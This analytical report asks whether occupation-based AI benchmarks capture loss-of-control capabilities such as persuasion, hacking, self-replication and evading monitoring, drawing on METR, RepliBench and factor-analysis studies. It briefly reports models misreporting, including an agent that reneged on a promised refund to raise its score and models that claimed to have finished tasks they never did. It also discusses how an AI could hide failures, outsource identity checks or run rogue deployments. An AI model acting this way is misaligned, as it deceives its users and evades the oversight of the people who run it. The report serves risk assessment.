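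METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* borrows three categories from criminal investigation: the means to cause harm, the motive to attempt it, and the opportunity to succeed despite safeguards. Means corresponds roughly to capability and is the only one of the three that belongs on a list of capabilities. Motive corresponds roughly to propensity, and opportunity to access and permissions together with the strength of monitoring.

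### Which combination would be enough?

Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how many of these capabilities an AI would need and how good it would have to be at each. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) still treat assessing control-undermining capabilities, and defining clear red lines for them, as problems for future research. More than 100 people contributed to that document, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes.

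Carlsmith has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists. His own definition is closer to a necessary condition than a sufficient one, so it deliberately includes some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers.

Bengio and colleagues point out that to cause loss of control, an AI would need to combine its capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments, which is much harder than showing each one in a separate test. Suppose, for illustration, that a pathway to loss of control has 20 steps and an AI has a 90% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent and the AI gets one try at each, it will complete the pathway about 12% of the time.

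The value of one capability can also depend on others. If the same AI can hide its failures well enough to retry each failed step once, its chance of success rises to 99% per step and about 82% overall. For an AI with only a 50% chance at each step, the same second try raises the overall chance to just 0.3%. It would therefore be hard to say how dangerous concealment is without knowing what else the AI can do.

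An AI may also be able to make up for a capability it lacks. Shevlane and colleagues note that a user could supply it, or the AI could outsource the work to people or other AI systems. For example, an AI that can't pass an identity check might pay someone to open an account for it. This makes it risky to infer safety from a single low score. Safety also depends on how much help is available, which no test of the model alone can measure.

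How much capability an AI needs also depends on the outcome. METR judged that AI agents inside companies in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that they lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust. Both require the same kinds of ability, but an AI needs much more of them to survive a determined effort to shut it down.

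### Necessary abilities and useful ones

One way to sort the listed capabilities is to imagine an AI without one of them and see which pathways to loss of control remain. A capability is necessary if every pathway in the threat model fails without it. If some pathways remain, the capability is useful but not necessary, although it may still make loss of control much more likely.

Few entries pass this test for active loss of control. Planning is the strongest candidate, since an AI that can't keep pursuing a course of action when something goes wrong would struggle to stay ahead of people trying to stop it. It would also need some way to defeat their efforts, either by evading oversight or by surviving attempts to shut it down once detected. Having at least one of these two abilities looks close to necessary, while each on its own is only useful.

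Persuasion and hacking can often substitute for each other. An AI that needs a password could talk an engineer into revealing it or exploit a flaw in the software. Money can also substitute for hacking. Carlsmith lists buying and renting as ways to get computing power, and an AI could also get it by hacking. Weapons are necessary only in threat models that end in violence or the threat of it.

Researchers often test for replication, but an AI that its operators depend on, and therefore keep running, might never need to copy itself. One commenter on the online essay *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* recalls that researchers introduced replication mainly as a benchmark, because it roughly correlated with other threats and was easier to measure, and that people later began treating it as a threat model in its own right. If that history is right, a high replication score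 is useful partly as a sign of other abilities, and a low one doesn't rule out pathways to loss of control that don't involve copying.

Skill at AI development doesn't fit neatly into either group. An escape may not require it, but an AI that can improve itself or build better successors could acquire the other capabilities it lacks. A model with this skill and few others might therefore deserve more concern than its current scores on other capabilities suggest. How much more depends on whether it could get the computing power and data it would need, which Carlsmith thinks could be a serious constraint.

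A list can also omit a necessary ability. Shevlane and colleagues left out many generally useful skills, such as understanding text and browsing the internet, while acknowledging that these could contribute to the dangers they describe. An AI that couldn't understand text would have trouble with almost every pathway to loss of control. But nearly every modern language model can understand text, so a reading test would do little to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

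## Which of these capabilities does paid work exercise?

Some of these capabilities resemble paid work. Salespeople persuade customers, managers raise and spend money, and security analysts look for weaknesses in computer systems. Others, such as hiding one's actions from the people responsible for checking them, have no obvious counterpart. An occupational task suite can measure a capability well only if some occupation practices it and has enough economic weight to affect the score. The paid work must also include the part of the capability that would be hard for an AI escaping control.

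That last condition is hard to meet because paid work is usually authorized, cooperative and checked. An employer gives an accountant access to the ledgers, colleagues answer the accountant's questions, and a supervisor reviews the finished accounts. An AI escaping control might have to gain access nobody had given it, deal with people trying to stop it, and get past any supervisor checking its work.

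GDPval gives a sense of how much checking contributes. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 completed tasks 90 times as fast as human experts without human review. If an expert reviewed each deliverable, which took 109 minutes on average, and redid the unsatisfactory ones, the work went only 1.12 times as fast as it would have without AI. Experts also rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a label that covers giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Newer models do better on GDPval, but an AI acting without people's knowledge would still have no employer who might catch a catastrophic mistake before it did damage.

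### The closest occupations and their weight

The table pairs each capability with the occupations that come closest to practicing it. The wage shares use the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for May 2025. For example, 37,200 computer and information research scientists earn an average of $153,930, or $5.7 billion in total, which is 0.05% of the national wage bill of about $10.85 trillion.

| Capability | Closest occupation | Jobs | Share of all wages | In GDPval? |
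|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing people | Sales occupations | 13,424,300 | 6.8% | Yes, eight of them |
| Influencing people | Lawyers | 754,500 | 1.3% | Yes |
| Acquiring resources | General and operations managers | 3,503,020 | 4.4% | Yes |
| Hacking | Information security analysts | 190,650 | 0.23% | No |
| AI research | Computer and information research scientists | 37,200 | 0.05% | No |
| Replication | Network and computer systems administrators | 314,340 | 0.30% | No |
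| Evading monitoring and situational awareness | None | – | 0% | No |

The pairings are rough, since no occupation uses only one capability, but the weights differ so much that better pairings would probably not change the overall picture. Sales counts for 29 times as much as information security and almost 130 times as much as computer research. An AI that went from failing every task in both of those small occupations to passing every one would gain about as much on a wage-weighted index as an AI that improved its score on sales tasks by just over four percentage points.

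### Influencing people

Persuasion has the most economic weight of the capabilities in the table. In O*NET's *Sales Representatives, Wholesale and Manufacturing, Except Technical and Scientific Products*, "Selling or Influencing Others" has an importance rating of 97 out of 100, ahead of "Getting Information" at 87. Not all sales work is persuasion, however. The sales group includes 3.1 million cashiers, who mainly take payments and together earn about a seventh of the group's total wages. But many people outside sales and law also persuade for a living, including managers, fundraisers and public relations staff.

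Some paid persuasion is adversarial. A trial lawyer must convince a judge while an opponent argues the other side, and a sales representative may have to persuade a wholesale buyer who has heard hundreds of pitches. But the buyer knows who the seller is and what the seller wants. An AI that needed to persuade an employee to break a security rule might have to conceal its identity and its goal, and the employee might have been trained in how to refuse.

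Occupational tests currently leave out much of what makes even ordinary sales work difficult. The government classifies eight of GDPval's 44 occupations as sales, so about 18% of GDPval's tasks are sales tasks, well above the share of wages that goes to sales. But GDPval excludes tasks that involve communication between individuals, so a model can write a sales proposal but never has to answer a customer's objections to it.

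Other benchmarks do little to fill this gap. Wang and colleagues classify only two of their 43 agent benchmarks as social. The larger, Sotopia, has 3,860 tasks in which AI agents interact with each other in simulated social situations.

Researchers have studied persuasion more directly in experiments with people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest of these studies. In three experiments, almost 77,000 people in the UK talked with language models that tried to change their minds, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiments used 19 models and covered 707 political issues.

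Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the participant mattered less. In a single conversation, the most persuasive combination moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is another reason to doubt that occupational scores track persuasive power. An expert grading a sales proposal would presumably mark it down for false claims, so a model could become more persuasive but score lower.

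*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who could earn a bonus for persuading others. More than 1,200 people took part in an online quiz. Some answered the questions while either the model or another participant tried to steer them toward a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers followed the model's suggestion about 8 percentage points more often than a human's, and the model was more persuasive both when it argued for the correct answer and when it tried to deceive them.

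This experiment is closer to the capability that matters for loss of control because it includes deception and the quiz takers lost money when they believed a wrong answer. But they had only a small bonus at stake, while someone who gives a stranger access to a company's servers could lose their job. Neither experiment tested whether a model could get a person to do something they knew was against the rules.

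Uuk and colleagues rate persuasion as only a "weakly plausible" contributor to loss of control, because the studies they reviewed were few or limited to narrow settings. This rating reflects the quality of the evidence on models up to mid-2025, not how persuasive today's models are. The two experiments described here are strong evidence that models can change opinions, but much weaker evidence that they could recruit an accomplice.

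### Acquiring resources

Employees usually make money for an organization that already has a bank account, customers and a legal identity. Workers who have to find their own customers are mostly self-employed, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey excludes the self-employed. Weighting by wages therefore leaves out the self-employed people whose work is closest to what an escaped AI would have to do.

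Freelance projects like those in the Remote Labor Index only partly test whether an AI can earn money, because the AI doesn't have to find the client, agree on a price or collect the payment. An AI could do well on the animation projects without being able to earn money from animation on its own.

In some tests, an AI runs a whole business. In Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, an AI agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices, order stock and deal with complaints, and its score is the money it has at the end. Some suppliers try to overcharge it, so the test includes some adversarial behavior.

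When the test launched in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best result, about $5,500. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026, and newer models have probably done better. Andon Labs also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. Paying the refund would have lowered the score, which depended only on the final balance, but a professional reviewer would have objected to the broken promise.

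Real customers can be harder to deal with than simulated ones. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers for unusual requests, but staff talked it into discounts, it sold some goods for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money. The result is weak evidence of what current models can do, because Sonnet 3.7 is an early model, but it shows why a business test needs people who are trying to get a better deal.

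A test of whether an AI could support itself should count the AI's own running costs, which could far exceed what it earns in a test like this. If a large model needs eight specialized chips, each renting for $2 an hour, running it continuously would cost about $140,000 a year, more than 17 times the profitable vending business's balance of $8,000. A vending machine limits how much even a perfect manager can earn, though, so an AI might earn more in some other way.

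Tests of running a business also tend to supply things an escaped AI would lack. Anthropic's shop had a legal owner, and Vending-Bench 2 provides the starting cash and the account. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, discussed below, tests self-replication and includes an identity check of the kind that banks use. The models tested in 2025 had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but failed the identity check completely. *RepliBench* concludes that without human helpers, such models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system.

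Business competence is probably relevant to acquiring resources, and occupational suites give business plenty of weight. But they mostly leave out getting started without an identity or an employer.

### Hacking

Some people are paid to find weaknesses in computer systems, although most security work is defensive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* describes information security analysts as people who plan, set up and monitor measures to protect networks and information. They also assess systems for vulnerabilities, which is the part of the job most relevant to hacking.

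O*NET has a closer match in penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission. Their listed tasks include "Identify security system weaknesses, using penetration tests." But the wage statistics count them only within a residual category, "Computer occupations, all other", which has 435,370 jobs and 0.49% of national wages. Most of those jobs don't involve attacking computers. Even if all of them did, this category and information security analysts together would account for only 0.72% of wages.

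GDPval includes neither information security analysts nor penetration testers. Information security analysts did not rank high enough by total pay, and penetration testers were never ranked because they fall under an "All Other" category. GDPval removed all such categories before ranking, which cut the list from 831 occupations to 761. This is reasonable for a test of typical work, since these categories mix many unrelated jobs, but it also removes some unusual jobs that matter for risk.

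GDPval includes software developers and managers of computer systems, so some of its tasks may involve security. The 43 benchmarks in the study by Wang and colleagues concentrate heavily on programming, but none is devoted to security. A set of benchmarks can therefore include many computing tasks without measuring hacking. Dedicated security benchmarks do measure it, but they weren't designed to represent the labor market.

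When an occupational suite does include penetration testing, the paid work involves most of what makes a criminal attack difficult. A client's permission does not make flaws easier to find, and the tester faces the same defenses that a criminal would. The client's security staff may not know that the attack is a test.

Penetration testing differs from hacking in a loss-of-control scenario mainly in the consequences of being detected. A tester who gets caught can report that as a useful result, while an AI that gets caught may lose its access and alert its operators. A realistic test of hacking for loss of control would therefore have to penalize detection. Routine defensive work, such as keeping security software up to date, is a weaker proxy than penetration testing because it may not involve finding any new flaw.

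### AI research

Official statistics have no category for AI research. The closest occupation is computer and information research scientist. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes people in this occupation as designing "innovative uses for new and existing computing technology," and that work covers far more than AI. Many people who build AI systems probably count instead as software developers, who earn 2.3% of all wages, or as data scientists, who earn 0.31%.

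The 0.05% figure for research scientists is therefore not an estimate of employer spending on AI research. It could be too high because it includes other kinds of computer research, or too low because it leaves out AI engineers with other job titles. Adding all software developers would give a much worse estimate, since most of them work on ordinary software. A benchmark designer who wanted to give AI research its own weight would need data from another source.

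GDPval includes software developers but not research scientists. Among the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied, MLE-Bench and MLGym are directly about machine learning engineering and research. Together they have 101 tasks, about 0.14% of the whole collection.

Unlike the other capabilities, AI research can be the same activity in paid work as in a loss-of-control scenario. In threat models where AI speeds up its own development, it may do so at an AI company, with the company's permission and computers, while people check its results. The AI would then not need to hide or overcome anyone's resistance, so an occupational test of AI research could directly measure a risk-relevant capability.

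Such a test might not capture the scale of the work. A researcher may spend months deciding which ideas are worth trying, running experiments that take days, and abandoning most of the ideas. A task that supplies the idea and requires working code leaves out much of that judgment. Tests of many professions have this problem, but it matters more for AI research because a system that can choose good research directions could speed up AI progress much more than one that only carries out instructions.

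Economic weighting also understates the importance of AI research for a more basic reason. A few thousand researchers can affect the abilities of a model that hundreds of millions of people use, but the weight depends only on the number of researchers and their salaries, so it would stay small even if their work became much more consequential.

### Replication

System administrators do many of the tasks an AI would need to do to copy itself onto new computers, such as setting up servers, installing software, moving large files and keeping services running. No human job involves self-replication itself, so replication is a useful case for comparing a whole capability with its parts.

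*RepliBench*, a set of tests from AISI, measures the component skills of self-replication. The table shows its four areas, the paid work closest to each, and how models did in 2025.

| Area | Closest paid work | What models could do | Where they struggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Purchasing and online business | Use cloud providers' websites, choose suitable computers and handle cryptocurrency | Passing an identity check |
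| Obtaining the model's weights | Transferring files between servers | Copy the weights out under simple security | More realistic defenses |
| Replicating onto new computers | Server administration | Start new cloud computers | Setting up a robust copy from scratch |
| Persisting there | Keeping a service running | Some component tasks | Keeping long-term access |

Models did best on tasks with a clearly defined interface, such as a cloud provider's website, and these tasks also most resemble ordinary office or technical work. They did worst when a system was designed to keep them out or when a copy of the model had to keep working without help.

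The AI Security Institute reports that the best model had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine of the 20 when it attempted only the hardest versions. The institute counted a task as a success if at least one of ten attempts worked. Most paid work requires more reliability than this. A model with only a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

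Whether a success rate for ten attempts is too generous for measuring risk depends on whether the AI can try again after failing. An AI setting up a server might be able to retry many times without anyone noticing, but one that fails while copying its own weights out of a guarded system may set off an alarm and never get another chance.

The scores could also understate the models' abilities. Some models did nothing on a task but claimed to have finished it, skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

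AISI argues that if a model can't do all of the component tasks, it probably can't replicate on its own, provided AISI has broken the process down correctly. A model that passes every component might still fail to combine them, so AISI doesn't argue that passing them all shows a model can replicate.

These results are old, and AISI expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially because better image generation had become available after it ran the tests. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found fast increases in self-replication capabilities, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. In that report, two leading models had success rates above 60% on AISI's self-replication tests, though AISI still thought an attempt under real-world conditions was unlikely to succeed.

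Researchers interpret the evidence on replication differently. Uuk and colleagues found only two studies that met their criteria, one supporting the capability and one against it, and rated the evidence "speculative", their lowest category. Their review predates the most recent of these results, but they also questioned whether laboratory results carry over to real deployments. That concern applies to newer models too, because AISI tests them in isolated environments and simulates many of the outside services.

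A benchmark suite based on occupations would not test most of the capabilities under debate. System administrators earn 0.30% of all wages, and GDPval leaves them out. Tasks based on their work would probably resemble the parts of RepliBench that models found easiest, because an employer normally supplies the accounts and permissions.

### Evading monitoring and situational awareness

O*NET has no occupation that consists of evading one's own employer's oversight, because employers pay for work that others can check and don't normally pay people to avoid the checks. It also has none that consists of situational awareness in AI researchers' sense, which includes working out whether a situation is real or part of a training process.

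Bengio and colleagues report that evaluators have found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. However, Uuk and colleagues judged that the evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness in models up to mid-2025.

Some occupations do require a detailed understanding of how monitoring works. Accountants and auditors, who earn about 1.3% of wages, look for signs that someone has hidden a transaction. Compliance officers, who earn another 0.34%, check whether organizations follow the rules. GDPval includes both occupations. A model that can predict what an auditor will look for can also, to some extent, predict what the auditor might miss.

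This makes auditing a possible but weak indirect measure of the knowledge that evasion requires. Evading a monitor also takes consistent behavior over time, often without knowing exactly what the monitor can see. An auditing task ends when the model has found the problem or failed to find it, and nobody watches for signs that the model is hiding something. A model with a high score could therefore be either good or bad at evading monitoring.

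### Are fraud, espionage and security testing counterexamples?

Fraudsters make money by deceiving people under false identities, spies work undetected for years, and penetration testers are paid to break into computer systems. These jobs seem to contradict the claim that paid work doesn't exercise the most worrying capabilities.

The objection is right that some paid human work exercises these capabilities. Fraud investigators and intelligence officers, for example, show that people can learn these skills and that someone will pay for them. Their experience could also help test designers. A former fraud investigator could write a realistic task about gaining someone's trust, and a former intelligence officer could explain what makes a cover story hard to maintain.

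But a suite based on labor statistics would contain little of this work. O*NET has no entry for fraudsters, and their income does not appear in the wage statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey excludes military-specific occupations, including those in military intelligence. O*NET classes civilian intelligence analysts with detectives and criminal investigators, a group with 114,430 jobs and 0.10% of wages. O*NET lists penetration testers, but the wage data combine them with other computer workers.

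GDPval's 44 occupations include one of these, private detectives, who sometimes have to follow people without being noticed. GDPval gives them as many tasks as software developers or lawyers, but every task ends in a digital deliverable. A detective task can therefore test whether a model writes a good investigation report, but not whether the subject noticed the investigation.

Deceiving outsiders also differs from deceiving one's own employer. A spy hides from a foreign government with help from an agency that supplies money, documents and a way home, whereas an AI evading its developer's monitoring would be hiding from the organization that runs it and can inspect its work. The closest human case is probably a double agent, who draws a salary from the employer being deceived, and a benchmark suite designed to represent the labor market is unlikely to include that kind of work.

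The counterexamples are strongest for hacking, because authorized and unauthorized hacking require many of the same skills. They are weaker for replication and evading monitoring, because people in even the most relevant jobs have an organization's support. For all three capabilities, a benchmark designer would do better to choose tasks that test the capability directly than to rely on enough of them appearing in a sample of occupations.

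### Where the proxy fails for each capability

The final table shows how the three ways a proxy can fail apply to a suite that draws on every O*NET occupation and weights each by pay. A weight below 0.5% counts as negligible. GDPval covers fewer occupations, so it also has no separate occupation for hacking, AI research or system administration.

| Capability | Does the suite leave it out? | Is its weight negligible? | Does the suite test only an easier form? |
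|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing people | No | No | Usually, because the listener is absent or has little reason to resist |
| Acquiring resources | No, but self-employed workers get no weight | No | Usually, because the business and its legal identity already exist |
| Hacking | No | Yes, for security analysts | Partly, because much security work is routine defense |
| AI research | No | Yes, for research scientists | Only if tasks leave out choosing what to study |
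| Replication | It includes some parts but not the whole | Yes | Yes, because an employer supplies the accounts and permissions |
| Evading monitoring and situational awareness | Yes | Yes, the weight is zero | No direct test, although auditing covers some related knowledge |

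## Do competence at ordinary work and the risk-relevant capabilities rise together?

Scores on an occupational suite that never tests hacking could still indicate growing hacking ability if models that improve at ordinary work also improve at everything else. They largely do. Models that do well on one kind of test usually do well on others, including tests of professional work. But researchers have checked this for only a few of the risk-relevant capabilities, and a model can be far better at one kind of task than another even while it improves at both.

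### How one number can summarize many tests

The scores in this table are invented. They give the percentage of tasks that six models complete on three tests.

| Model | Accounting | Drafting contracts | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small A | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Small B | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Medium A | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Medium B | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Large A | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| Large B | 70 | 75 | 80 |

Each model averages 15, 45 or 75 across the three tests, depending on its size, and each of its scores is within five points of that average. The six averages are therefore enough to estimate all 18 scores quite well.

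Researchers look for this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum is called the first component, and in this table it captures 97% of the variation. Factor analysis is a related method that considers only the variation the tests share. When a single dimension accounts for much of the variation, researchers call it a general factor.

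Accounting and hacking have a correlation of 0.92 here, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation is high only because larger models do better at both. Between two models of the same size, the one that is better at accounting is always worse at hacking, so the high correlation doesn't show that they are nearly the same ability. Similarly, among children aged 4 to 14, taller ones know more words because they tend to be older, but a tall 10-year-old needn't know more words than a short one.

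Real comparisons have this problem too, because they usually mix old, small models with new, large ones. The research group Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as math, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates pushes such figures up, since a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

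### How much do scores on real benchmarks have in common?

Several studies have estimated the size of the general factor. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and math that were standard at the time. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed a more varied set that included video and computer use. The two most recent analyses are *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

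| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 70.8% |
| Ren and colleagues, base models | 27 | 12 | 78.3% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |

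Base models haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants. Zhu counts 96 configurations, so one model can appear several times with different reasoning settings. The two 2026 analyses agree closely, but both use scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Zhu's study is the most relevant here because four of its 12 benchmarks, including GDPval, test professional work or multi-step tool use. If ordinary work required its own kind of ability, these four should share something that the academic benchmarks lack. They did not form a separate factor under a rule that Zhu set before the analysis.

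Zhu also tried to predict each work benchmark from the other 11. Models' average scores on those 11 explained 77% of the variation in their work scores, and a summary with three factors explained 81%. The three-factor summary predicted better than the average under the statistical methods that fit best, but worse under another family of methods. The 11 predictors include the other work benchmarks, so these results don't show how well academic tests alone would predict work scores.

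Some of the general factor reflects progress over time. When Zhu removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicts, the largest factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample is small enough that the true drop could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Either way, a substantial general factor seems to remain among models of similar age.

Researchers haven't settled how many dimensions of ability AI models have. They have found one, three or eight, depending on the tests, the models and the statistical rule. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes some of the disagreement to test collections that don't cover all the relevant abilities. That is a serious limitation here, because researchers can't discover that persuasion behaves differently from other abilities if none of their benchmarks tests it. The eight academic benchmarks in Zhu's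 study, for example, cover knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long texts and following instructions.

### Is there one underlying ability?

A general factor could exist for two reasons, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent", and benchmark scores would look much the same either way. In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

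Epoch AI found weak evidence for the contingent explanation in the second-largest dimension of its data, which was only borderline significant. Models high on this dimension were good at acting as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced math, and the five highest were all Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at math as a side effect. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is stronger evidence, because developers would have less reason to buy it if improving one skill improved all the others.

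If the general factor reflects one deep ability, a high score on office work is a good reason to expect skill at hacking or replication, even if nobody has tested for them. If the factor is contingent, it covers only the abilities that developers are paying to improve. Customers pay for coding, and much of hacking uses the same knowledge. But no customer pays for a model that can hide its actions from its developer, so that ability would improve only as a by-product of other improvements, such as better planning.

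### Do tests of dangerous abilities follow the same pattern?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who compared models' general capability with their scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The correlation was 0.86 for cybersecurity, 0.875 for biology and 0.81 for chemistry. (The paper prints these figures as negative because it reverses the scores so that higher means safer.) So the more capable models of 2024 also tended to know more about how to attack computer systems.

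Even a correlation of 0.86 leaves a lot of room for error. If someone used 26 models' general capability ranks to predict their cybersecurity ranks, the typical prediction would be off by about four places, compared with seven or eight if they guessed the middle rank every time. That is a big improvement, but a model could easily rank several places higher on cybersecurity than on general capability.

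The test also measures knowledge, and a model that knows how an attack works may not be able to carry it out against a defended system. Carrying out an attack takes persistence and the ability to recover from mistakes, which multiple-choice questions don't require.

Other safety-related measures did not rise with general capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, had a correlation with general capability of between −0.28 and −0.43. Ren and colleagues found it hard to tell in advance which tests would correlate with general capability, and they recommend measuring the correlation instead of arguing about it. It would therefore be unwise to assume that persuasion or replication rises with general capability just because the link seems plausible.

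There is some reason to doubt that persuasiveness rises with competence at ordinary work. In UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, special training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Two versions of one model could therefore do office work about equally well but differ greatly in persuasiveness.

None of the factor studies in the table tests replication or evasion of oversight, so they provide no direct evidence on either. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on risk as a whole. It combines tests of motive, capability and evasion, and finds that the differences in risk between 13 models "cannot be explained by capability alone".

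### METR's case for measuring general autonomy

Even if dangerous abilities don't all rise together, it might make sense to start with a general measure. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, argued for this in a 2024 interview with Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. METR was focusing on whether models could act autonomously and do AI research, and left most tests of specific dangers, such as biological weapons, to specialists.

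One of her reasons is that it is hard to know which missing ability is keeping a model from causing a catastrophe. If evaluators guess wrong, a low score on the ability they test will falsely reassure them. Asking a model to carry out a long task from start to finish avoids the guess, because the model needs every ability the task requires.

Barnes also expects autonomy to matter in most of the worst scenarios, because she thinks they require either an AI that can gather resources and carry out a plan step by step, or one with an extremely high level of some narrow ability, such as persuasion. If many copies of a model tried to manipulate people but couldn't share plans or learn from one another, each would have to be extraordinarily persuasive to achieve much. Copies that could coordinate might do serious damage with less skill.

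Her third reason is that reassuring results from earlier tests for specific dangers become less reliable once a model is highly autonomous. Evaluators who conclude that a model can't design a biological weapon have tested it for a limited time, with a limited budget. A model that could earn money, run many copies of itself and experiment with its own instructions might put far more effort into drawing out its abilities than the evaluators did.

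These are good reasons to measure autonomy but weaker reasons to measure occupational breadth. A model could be highly autonomous on a computer without knowing much about nursing or property management. METR's test tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its general measure is closer to the risk-relevant capabilities than GDPval is.

Barnes was also unsure whether tasks designed for different threats measure different things or mostly test the same basic ability to keep making progress, and she wanted someone to check. If they mostly test the same ability, a general measure would miss little of what the separate tests measure. The correlation of 0.86 for cybersecurity knowledge is encouraging, but it doesn't answer her question, which is about long practical tasks.

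### How far apart can abilities be?

Correlations say nothing about how good a model is at either task. METR's time horizons provide a way to compare levels. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human professional needs, at which it would succeed half the time. METR assumes that success falls with task length according to

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a β of 0.6, each doubling in length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on about 35% of two-hour tasks and 8% of 16-hour tasks.

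In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied this model to nine existing benchmarks. METR estimated both h and β from results for individual tasks or difficulty levels where these were available. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed β was 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Rate of improvement |
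|---|---|---|
| Software, math and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | Doubling every 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

The gap for computer use is striking because the task seems ordinary. A model that could handle a 100-minute programming problem might manage only one to two and a half minutes of clicking through menus and forms. Both skills improved at similar rates, so computer use was roughly two years behind. Closing a fiftyfold gap takes between five and six doublings, or nearly two years at four months each.

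Some of that gap came from a narrow weakness. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, had traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR also had less data for computer use than for software, so its computer-use estimates are rough. The levels are also out of date. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison still shows how far apart two abilities can be while both improve quickly.

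METR also found no significant correlation between the price range of jobs on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work, and the success of OpenAI's o1 model on them. This result covers only one early model on one benchmark, but it is a reason for caution about weighting tasks by economic value, since a higher-paid task may not be harder for the model.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as it tests new models, still cautions that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably "range over several orders of magnitude". A model with a ten-hour horizon in one occupation might therefore have a horizon of six minutes or less in another. Since May 2026 METR has also warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because its suite has too few tasks that long.

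Horizons on real work may be shorter than those on benchmarks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models handle much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than METR's chart suggests, based on data on AI use at both companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most jobs and that models do worse on messy ones. A score based on tidy tasks could therefore overstate both how much work a model can do and how well it would cope outside its developer's computers, where people and systems may not cooperate.

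### Office work, hacking and cryptography in 2026

Recent results suggest that AI models are much better at some security skills than at ordinary office work. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available credit on average. This first round used 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

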